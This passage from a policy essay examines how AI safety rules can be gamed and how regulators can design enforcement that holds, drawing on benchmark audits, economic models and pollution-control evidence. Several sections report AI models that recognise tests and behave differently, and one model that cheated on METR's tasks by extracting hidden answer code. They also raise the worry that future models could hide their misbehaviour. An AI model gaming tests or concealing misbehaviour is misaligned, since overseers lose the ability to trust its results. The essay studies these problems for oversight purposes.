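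A threshold used as a filter still needs updating, and updating takes commitment. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers are harmless, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a higher threshold reflects new evidence or a favour to developers. A regulator that wants to be lenient can also leave the threshold unchanged and let it become looser every year as algorithms improve, which is even harder to notice.

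### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks measure a model's behaviour more directly than compute does, but many safety benchmarks partly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave a few dozen language models a general capability score, based on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and checked how closely their safety scores correlated with it. A correlation of 100% means that the two scores rank the models identically, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

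| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get around its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply agree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

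Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined tended to follow capability closely. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams. A company could train a larger model and present its better scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

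A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a regulator, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whatever the reason. But if the next, larger model will reach the pass mark anyway, the developer does not have to do any safety work to pass. Such a pass mark may also distract from the dangers in the bottom rows, which get worse as models become more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that somebody could reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because GPT-2 cannot help anyone design a weapon.

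The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later work is a little more encouraging about whether safety training matters. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that training aimed at safe behaviour made models much less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict. So a better score can reflect real safety work, at least on some tests.

Other recent audits found problems with the scores themselves. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of harmful requests that a well-known safety ranking uses to test whether models refuse. Three no longer distinguished between models because almost every model passed almost every item. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average pass rate was 67%, but no single tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which items.

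The mix of test items matters if a regulator sets a pass mark for the total score. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model could comply with every chemical and biological request and still score 86% by refusing all the others. A developer whose model refused half of the copyright requests could gain almost 13 points by making it refuse the rest.

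Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an even simpler weakness in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of what AI agents did. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, even though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. This happens because of the scoring formula, and under a different one the program would score no better than a coin toss. Regulators should try a few trivial strategies on a test before they rely on it.

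### Models that recognise a test

Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Even if the developer is honest, a model might therefore pass a behavioural test and behave badly afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's internal workings and training records would not solve this problem, so making developers disclose more becomes less effective as models become more capable. Rost alone rated the regulatory systems in the paper and offers its wider patterns as hypotheses. But if the argument is right, observable standards will become less useful as the stakes rise.

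METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited flaws in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

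| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on general trends and other scores that OpenAI had shared.

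Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. The usual method is a sensible way to measure what a model can do without cheating, but it would make cheating an advantage under this law, since every detected attempt lowers the estimate. A regulator that could choose the method after seeing the results would have as much discretion as one applying a vague limit on risk. It would have to fix the method in advance, along with the wording of the instructions, because METR believes the wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

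Making the cheating rate itself a target could be worse. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something more serious. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to hide its misbehavior. Distinguishing hidden misbehavior from real improvement would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal evaluation before release does not provide.

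### Requirements that are harder to game

A single score is the easiest requirement to game because the developer knows exactly what to improve. Other observable requirements give outsiders more chance to notice something the people who wrote the rule did not think of.

A developer can pass a test without becoming safer if the test grades its published safety plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such plans item by item. One developer received only 25% for how its plan accounts for improvements added after training. The graders welcomed its mention of automated AI research but wanted more detail, particularly about models that can do better by using more compute on each answer. A developer could raise such a grade just by writing a better document, so regulators should not require a minimum grade. The plan is more useful as a record of specific promises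 that outsiders can compare with what the developer does.

A developer that monitors its models badly will find fewer incidents, so incident reports are easy to game if the regulator judges developers by how many incidents they report. METR listed OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring and its willingness to share the incidents it found as good practices. A regulator that fined a company for every incident it reported would discourage both. It would do better to penalise concealment heavily and honest reports lightly or not at all, at least when the incident did not result from breaking another rule.

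Access for outside examiners is probably the hardest to game, because they can choose their questions after the developer has finished the model. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a less restricted version, and the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests that policymakers consider legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, which would make it easier for people without agreements like METR's to take part.

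In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer that cannot measure the work it wants can instead restrict the activities that compete with that work. A developer neglects unmeasured safety work partly because it wants to release quickly, so a regulator could require a minimum period between the end of training and release. The dates would be fairly easy to check if the rule defined when training ends. The waiting period would reduce what the developer gains by skipping safety work, though it would not make the developer use the time well.

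### What the remedies ask of the regulator

One way to counter gaming is to keep changing the test. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends combining fixed tests with refreshed ones and with tests in which someone tries to make the model fail. But people rarely keep tests up to date voluntarily. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) interviewed people who create safety benchmarks. The interviewees knew that test questions leak into training data and that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it, yet most had not updated their benchmarks and had no plans to.

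A regulator that relied on rotating tests would have to pay for new ones every year, even when nothing had gone wrong. If it stopped, developers would keep passing the old test and the public would see good results. New questions must also stay secret until developers have taken the test. This makes the standard less visible, although the regulator could publish the questions afterwards.

Another reply is to use several measures at once. Wang and colleagues ran three tests of AI agents on the same 18 models. If the pass mark were 0.6 on each test, using the fairer of the R-Judge scores, all 18 models would pass at least one, so every developer could pass by choosing its own test. Only seven models would pass all three.

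Adding measures leaves developers less unmeasured work to neglect, but it also produces more mistakes. If each of five tests independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, about 23% of safe models would fail at least one. Developers would then have good reasons to ask for exceptions, and the regulator would have to grant only the deserved ones. It would also have to avoid averaging the scores, because a good result on copyright could then make up for a bad one on biological weapons.

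The last remedy is to examine a few randomly chosen models in depth. A developer that does not know what the examiners will look at cannot concentrate its effort there. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the developer saves 5 by dropping five weeks of searching for new dangers, but loses 50 if an examination reveals this. It will keep searching if the chance of being found out is above 10%. If it expects the regulator to waive half of the penalties, the chance must exceed 20%.

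Random checks require the most commitment of the three, because the regulator has to keep paying experts even when they find nothing. As in the inspection game, outsiders would struggle to notice if it stopped. The experts' findings would also be judgements, which are easier to explain away than a failed test. By the reasoning in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed fee is safer than a bonus for each fault if nobody can measure how well the experts search, because a bonus would encourage them to look for the faults that are easiest to count.

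## AI rules designed to hold without a promise

Rotating tests and random examinations fail if the regulator loses interest in them. A regulator that is too eager to tighten standards can also cause problems. If a developer finds a cheap way to make its models refuse dangerous requests and shows the regulator how well it works, the regulator learns that developers can afford a stricter standard and has good reason to impose one the next year. A developer that foresees this may keep the discovery to itself, or never look for it.

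### The ratchet effect

Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic case is a factory in a planned economy that beats its target one year and gets a higher target the next. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole modelled it in 1985, with a planner who revises a firm's rewards after seeing what the firm can do. In 1988 Laffont and Tirole showed that when a regulator cannot commit, some firms with different abilities will perform alike whatever rewards it offers at the start, because the more capable ones hold back.

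In a two-year example with invented numbers, a developer earns 10 a year from releasing a model, before safety costs. Each unit of safety costs the developer 1 if it is able and 2 if it is not, and the regulator thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is able. The standard is 4 units, which either kind of developer can afford. In the first year only, the regulator offers a reward worth 5, such as faster approval, for delivering 8 units.

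If the developer delivers 8, the regulator knows that the developer is able, so it wants to demand 8 from then on. If the developer delivers 4, the regulator learns nothing and keeps the standard at 4, because a standard of 8 would probably drive the developer out of the market.

| What the able developer does | Profit in year one | Profit in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
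| Delivers 8, and the standard rises to 8 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Delivers 8, and the standard stays at 4 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

If the regulator could promise to ignore what it learned, the able developer would deliver 8 units in the first year and 4 in the second. Without that promise, it delivers 4 in both years. The regulator could still persuade it to deliver 8 in the first year, but the reward would have to be worth more than 8 instead of more than 4.

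In Kleit's model, developers expected the regulator to relax the standard if they did badly, whereas here they expect it to tighten the standard if they do well. Both expectations give developers a reason to do little at first.

Observable compliance does not reduce the ratchet effect and can make it worse, because a developer has more to hide when the test reveals more. A pass-or-fail test reveals less than a score, since it shows that the developer met the standard but not how easily. Rivals can also weaken the effect, because once one developer has shown that the higher standard is affordable, the others gain little by pretending it isn't.

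### Making developers bet on their own models

A regulator can also try to draw on what developers know about their own models by charging a fee to take a safety test. If 5% of unsafe models pass by luck and a licence to sell is worth 250, a developer with an unsafe model can expect to gain 12.5 from the test, before the fee. It will take the test if the fee is lower than that, and if it fails it can try again with another unsafe model. A fee above 12.5 deters it.

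Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, develop this idea into a general scheme. The developer pays a fee C and chooses how heavily to bet on each test item before seeing the result. The results then determine the value of its licence, which the paper interprets as the highest price at which the developer may sell its service. After n items, the licence is worth

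C × (1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(hₙ − τ)), up to a maximum of R.

Here h is the model's score on an item, τ is the average score the rule requires developers to exceed, and λ is the developer's stake on that item.

Suppose C = 15 and R = 250, as in one of the paper's experiments. Suppose also that the rule requires a model to refuse more than 80% of dangerous requests, and that the developer keeps λ at 0.625. Each refusal then multiplies the value of the licence by 1.125, and each failure halves it.

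| Requests refused out of ten | Value of the licence | Gain or loss after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.7 | +33.7 |
| 9 | 21.6 | +6.6 |
| 8 | 9.6 | −5.4 |
| 7 | 4.3 | −10.7 |

A model that refuses 90% of such requests earns a licence worth 27.5 on average, while one that refuses 70% earns one worth 7.9. A developer that knows its model is bad therefore does not seek a licence, so the regulator does not have to identify the bad model itself. A developer that breaks the rule has at most a 6% chance (15 ÷ 250) of reaching the maximum, however it bets.

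Singh and colleagues tried a version of the scheme on programs that sort photographs of birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a carelessly trained program could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The regulator used the first 300 samples to set its baseline. After that, the more carefully trained program's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the other program's licence never recovered the fee of 15.

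The scheme is cheap to run because the regulator needs to see only the model's answers, not its inner workings. But a model that recognises the test or has trained on the questions will win its bets even if it is unsafe. The licence must also limit everything the developer hopes to gain. If reaching the market first were worth 1,000 to a developer, a 6% chance of a full licence would be worth 60, and a fee of 15 would not deter it.

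Some rules cannot work this way. Suppose a service must refuse more than 80% of requests about biological weapons and more than 80% of those about cyberattacks. One model refuses all the biological weapons requests and 70% of the cyberattack requests, and another does the opposite, so both break the rule. If the developer sends each request to one of them at random, the service refuses 85% of both kinds and complies. But a bet on a test item that loses money on average for each model also loses money on average for the mixture, because the mixture's average result is halfway between theirs. So a regulator that wants to keep out the two models must also keep out the mixture, along with any honest developer whose single model refuses 85% of both kinds.

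Singh and colleagues prove in general that, apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, a scheme can keep out every non-compliant developer and attract every compliant one if and only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Checklists usually fail this condition. The regulator can treat all the mixtures as violations, which turns away some good developers, or set a limit on a weighted average, which again lets good results make up for bad ones.

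The scheme also relies on a promise, though less obviously. If it works, only developers with good models enter, so the regulator can infer that every bad result was bad luck. Restricting the licence of a safe model then seems pointless, and the regulator will be tempted to let the developer off. Developers with bad models would foresee this and enter. The monetary model has the same problem of undeserved punishment, but the paper's model does not let the regulator go back on a licence's terms. Collecting the fee in advance helps, because the regulator then holds some of the money before it has any reason to be lenient.

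Staking does not eliminate the ratchet effect either. A developer that bets heavily shows that it expects to pass easily, and the regulator could respond by raising τ next time. Able developers might therefore bet less.

### Choosing when to look

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates the choice of which stage of a model's life to regulate from the choice of when to check compliance. A rule can restrict how developers use training data, set standards for the finished model before release, or set standards for the results after release. The regulator can check compliance at the stage the rule covers or later.

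In their example, a lender uses software to decide who gets credit. The lender chooses between a risky policy, which lends to many people, and a cautious one. The regulator's payoff from the risky policy is 5 if the economy is strong and −1 if it is weak. Its payoff from the cautious policy is 2 in either case. The lender always earns more from the risky policy. A quarter of the time, the training data show that the economy will certainly be weak. Otherwise, the chance of a strong economy is two-thirds. The regulator wants the cautious policy only when the data show that a weak economy is certain.

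The results below assume that an audit costs the regulator 0.5.

| Regulation | Regulator's average result | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty whenever loans go badly | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before every release | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Audit only after loans have gone badly | 2.625 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender choose the cautious policy every time, because even a sensible risky policy can turn out badly in a weak economy. A lighter penalty that just wiped out the lender's profit would work perfectly here, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. An audit checks whether the choice was reasonable given what the lender knew at the time. Auditing only after a bad outcome is cheaper, since loans go badly only a quarter of the time.

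Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to its policy and leave weaker commitment for later work. Dropping that assumption reverses the ranking of the two audits. Suppose the lender obeys the rule and the loans go badly. The regulator can work out that the economy was to blame. The harm has already happened, and an audit would cost 0.5 and find nothing, so a regulator that cannot commit skips it. The lender foresees this and always uses the risky policy, and the regulator's result falls back to 2.

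An audit before release can still prevent a loss. If the lender always asks to use the risky policy, there is a one-in-four chance that its data show a weak economy, and switching to the cautious policy then saves the regulator 3. The audit is therefore worth 0.75 on average, more than its cost of 0.5, so the regulator will carry it out without having promised to. The margin is small, though, and the regulator would skip an audit that cost 1. Fining lenders for asking could backfire, because if the fines made every lender honest, the audits would find nothing, as in the inspection game.

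This extends the paper's example, but it gives a reason to prefer examining AI models before release when the regulator's promises are weak. It assumes that the regulator values preventing harm and that harm begins with release, though some harm can come sooner, as it did in the Hugging Face hack.

The regulator must also understand the model it observes. Gillis and colleagues point out that it may have to rely on a simplified description of a complex model, and that the description must preserve whatever the two sides disagree about. Besides the risky and cautious lending policies, their example includes a third, badly made policy that nobody wants. A description that distinguishes this policy from the other two, but doesn't distinguish the risky policy from the cautious one, would be useless to the regulator, however accurate it was.

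### Quotas and speed limits

Another approach limits how far or how fast a developer can go, so that the regulator does not have to judge whether each model is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that keeps scaling up a technology and learns privately whether it is harmful. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. They look for the rule that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case, when the developer's learning goes in the least helpful way possible.

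The rule designed to hold without a promise charges the developer a fixed fee for taking part, adds no further tax on development, and sets a hard quota. Below the quota, the rule does not distort the developer's response to bad news. The developer favors the technology more than the regulator does, so if the developer wants to stop, the regulator would too.

The quota protects against a developer that is slightly too optimistic. If the danger is a rare disaster and the regulator taxes each unit of development instead of setting a quota, the developer becomes a little more confident as long as no disaster happens. That may be just enough for it to keep paying the tax when the regulator, given the same information, would stop. In the worst case, the regulator's loss has no limit. If the regulator also learns, the best quota changes with its beliefs.

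In that model, the developer learns only by scaling up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear however widely people use a technology. It assumes that scale can never go down, so scaling up quickly risks getting stuck with a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and adjusts the cap as the regulator learns. The developer pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it.

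For example, suppose a technology can run at scale 0, 1 or 2 for two years. There is a 70% chance that it is beneficial and worth 1 a year to society per unit of scale, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and worth −2. Only running it for a year at scale 1 or 2 reveals whether it is beneficial. The developer gains 3 a year per unit if the technology is beneficial and loses 2 if it is harmful.

| Scale in year one | Scale in year two | Society's average total | Developer's average total |
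|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 if beneficial, 1 if harmful | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 6 |

Without regulation, the developer goes straight to 2. The speed limit is 1 in the first year and rises to 2 only if the news is good.

A tax could achieve the same thing if the regulator knew the developer's payoffs. Charging 1 for the second unit in the first year would be enough here, because going straight to 2 is worth only 0.9 more to the developer. But if the developer gained 6 per unit instead of 3, going straight to 2 would be worth 3 more, and the tax would fail while the cap would still work.

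Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1 shows that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by setting the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. No rule can guarantee more, because the developer might know no more than the regulator. The theorem also shows that the developer's private knowledge never makes the result worse. In the example, a developer that secretly learned at the start that the technology was harmful would not scale up at all, and one that learned it was beneficial would scale up to the cap each year. Society would get 2.1 on average instead of 0.9.

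By Theorem 2, if there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. In the second year of the example, the regulator and the developer both want to go to a scale of 2 if the news is good, and neither wants to go further if it is bad. The regulator never has to do something it would rather not do, so it has no reason to abandon the rule.

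Other rules offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, a rule might combine the same cap with a discount for developers that scale all the way up to it. The regulator would prefer to cancel the discount when the time came, because it would want a developer with doubts to hold back.

Koh and Sanguanmoo list three ways a rule can fail to be time-consistent. A developer may change its behaviour to influence the next rule, much as in the ratchet effect. The regulator may learn that a danger the original rule guarded against is absent, so the rule looks unnecessary. Or the regulator may lose its reason to follow through once the technology has grown. Under the speed limit, the cap already equals what the regulator wants at each point, so the regulator has no reason to revise it.

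The theorem covers only some of the reasons a regulator might give up a rule. A rule passes its test unless some alternative would do at least as well for every way the developer might learn and every payoff it might have, and better for some. Real regulators give up rules for weaker reasons. For example, one that felt sure the developer was well informed might reasonably expect to do better by raising the cap, yet the original rule would still pass. The model also assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, but a new government that cared more about beating foreign rivals would want a higher cap.

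The model assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology, since the cap applies to the developer's actual path. For AI, it isn't obvious what to measure. Scale in the model can represent either development or deployment. If the rule capped training compute but let it double each year, and algorithms became six times as efficient each year, effective scale would grow twelvefold annually.

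Developers could also hide what they do. If the developer in the example secretly went to 2 in the first year, society would get 0.4, the same as without a rule. To prevent this, the regulator would have to inspect developers. With a speed limit, the regulator doesn't need to promise to keep the rule, but it still needs to promise to check compliance. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring and enforcement open. They do not claim that AI needs a speed limit yet, and they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in hindsight.

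### Rivals that hide their progress

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a regulator.

In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Pacing means both firms advance only as fast as safety does.

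Their main result divides the possibilities by the level of risk. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is a half. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the thresholds for that risk are (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1. Below 0.5, each firm would rather race whatever its rival does, so the firms can't pace forever. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the other firm is not. In between, both are equilibria. The firms would both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, because a rival that keeps racing would take the lead.

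The firms can see each other's progress in this version. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden for a lag L, until its developer deploys it. A firm can now race in secret while its rival paces. When the rival finds out and starts racing, it is behind by (1 − g)L, and it never catches up.

With a risk of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm, measured relative to current profits. Secret racing is worth about 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L), where L is the lag in the model's units of time. With no lag, racing is worth 0.345, so the firms can pace. Racing becomes more attractive as the lag grows, and overtakes pacing when L is about 0.61. The same calculation for other levels of risk gives the longest lag at which pacing can last.

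| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Openness therefore matters most when firms see a moderate danger to themselves. It cannot restrain firms that see little danger, and firms that see great danger can restrain themselves without it. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a disaster that mainly hurt other people would count as a low risk. Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

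The paper's model also assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until the developer deploys it. If hidden systems were dangerous before deployment, a firm would have less reason to race in secret because it would face the risk sooner, but any secret race would also put the public at risk sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedding an evaluator such as METR in the company to track it, which would shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of it. A rule requiring developers to report a model only on release would leave that lag unchanged. The firm could still dismiss the evaluator, and would most want to when it was about to pull ahead, but its rival would notice and could start racing the same day.

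## Evidence from pollution control

Nobody can yet tell whether an AI developer that passes a safety test has become safer. Pollution is easier to study because independent instruments can sometimes measure a factory's emissions, which researchers can then compare with what the company reported.

### Chinese power plants seen from space

At the end of 2013, China began requiring more than 14,000 firms to post hourly readings from automatic pollution monitors on public websites. On paper, this made emissions standards highly observable. In July 2014, tighter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing coal-fired power plants. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas in less polluted regions, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions.

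*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares the posted readings with a NASA satellite's measurements, which no plant could tamper with. Because the satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, the paper concentrates on 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. The table converts the paper's results from logarithms to percentages.

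| Isolated plants | New limit | Change in reported sulphur dioxide | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Most polluted regions | 50 | −40% | About zero |

In the less polluted regions, satellite measurements broadly matched the plants' reports. For plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two measures fell by almost exactly the same amount. In the regions with the strictest limit, plants reported the biggest cuts, but the satellite detected no reduction.

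The most likely explanation is that some plants misreported. In the strict regions, plants that stopped sending data for a few weeks tended to report much better compliance when the data resumed. The penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant that couldn't meet the limit had an incentive to falsify its data. Some plants may instead have moved production to dirtier units that had no monitors, which would mislead the public just as much. Karplus and colleagues checked whether neighbouring factories had increased their emissions and found no sign of it.

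The evidence from the strict regions is thin, though, because it comes from only 190 of the 901 monthly readings, which implies about seven plants. The satellite figures are also too imprecise to rule out a real fall of up to about 17%, but they would have shown a fall of about 28% if they had tracked the reports as closely as they did elsewhere.

Plants in the strict regions were already emitting only 89 milligrams on average before the deadline, so a limit of 200 would have required little of them, and the study does not show that the looser limit worked better. It better supports the narrower claim that a public number makes compliance observable only if the company cannot control the number, and that a stricter limit gives the company more reason to try. Even so, many plants admitted to missing the target, and plants in the strict regions reported meeting the new limit in only about half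 of all hours after the deadline. Karplus and colleagues suggest giving plants more time to meet tough standards while signalling strong enforcement, which only a regulator with some ability to commit could do.

### Readings that officials could alter

Local governments in China had a similar temptation. According to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), the central government rewarded them for meeting its targets for reducing air pollution, but they reported their own results.

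China then automated its monitoring stations, on different days in different cities. Installing a monitor does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in a city's reported pollution on that day suggests that the earlier figures were too low. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 such comparisons and finds that reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher.

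The American Economic Association, which published the study, puts the average increase at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. Reported pollution rose in more than 70% of cities, and 33 of these increases were statistically significant, so the manipulation seems to have involved more than a few dishonest officials. Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities, which would be hard to explain if the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones.

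The jump measures how misleading the old figures were, not whether automation made the air cleaner. But people did respond to the better information. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which are a good predictor of purchases, went up. Before automation, some people had presumably gone without protection because their government had told them the air was better than it was.

This is among the strongest evidence for observable enforcement, because the officials whose performance the monitors exposed were part of the government. A national AI regulator that reports on its own success would have a similar incentive to misreport as Chinese cities did. Automation worked because a machine can measure particles without relying on anyone's judgment. If a regulator had to judge whether a model's risk was reasonable, recording that judgment automatically would not ensure that it was honest.

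### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

A regulator can also have a third party take the measurements. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The rules included safeguards. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when one at a typical textile factory should have cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them. The industry then went to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following them up.

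Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors. At plants under the ordinary system, these were the results for particles in the air, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre:

| Share of readings | Auditors | Independent engineers |
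|---|---|---|
| Just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They also failed to report how clean some plants were, perhaps because making up an ordinary result was cheaper than taking a measurement.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. The new system had four parts:

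- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

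The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the limits had not changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and much of it from a few extremely dirty ones. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

The regulator's habits explain why. When it found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Plants near the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so they carried on as before. The written limit was the same for everyone, but plants obeyed the one the regulator enforced. Better information therefore helped only as far as the regulator was willing to act on it. Gujarat's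 regulator was fairly willing, and in the year before the study it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants at least once as a punishment.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four parts contributed. Auditors' reports became noticeably more accurate when the bonus for accuracy began, but the start of the bonus was not randomized. A two-year study also cannot show whether the engineers who did the rechecking would eventually have colluded with the auditors. A tentative estimate puts the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago.

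### Extra inspections that found little

At about the same time as the audit experiment, the same four economists tested in Gujarat whether a regulator should follow strict rules about which plants to visit. The result suggests that it should not, although the audit experiment might suggest otherwise.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the second experiment, which covered 960 plants. The researchers randomly chose 481 of them for extra inspections. Each of these plants was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another inspection in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group received the extra visits, but it could still decide where to send its usual ones.

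Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that more than doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The added inspections were random and turned up fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the plants it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that a random inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

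Duflo and colleagues then used a model to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. But they found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

These findings are compatible because a regulator with poor information can do much better than one with none and still remove far less pollution than it would with better information. Suppose, as an invented example, that one plant in five is very dirty, and that an inspection removes 10 units of pollution at a very dirty plant and 1 unit at any other. Inspecting plants at random removes 2.8 units per inspection on average. A regulator with poor information that picks a very dirty plant half the time removes 5.5, and one with perfect information removes 10.

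The threefold difference comes from simulations, not directly from the experiment, and it depends on the model's assumption that the regulator chooses inspections to cut pollution as much as possible. A regulator could instead use the same freedom to avoid its friends' factories. An outsider would find it hard to tell the two apart, because both would leave many plants alone.

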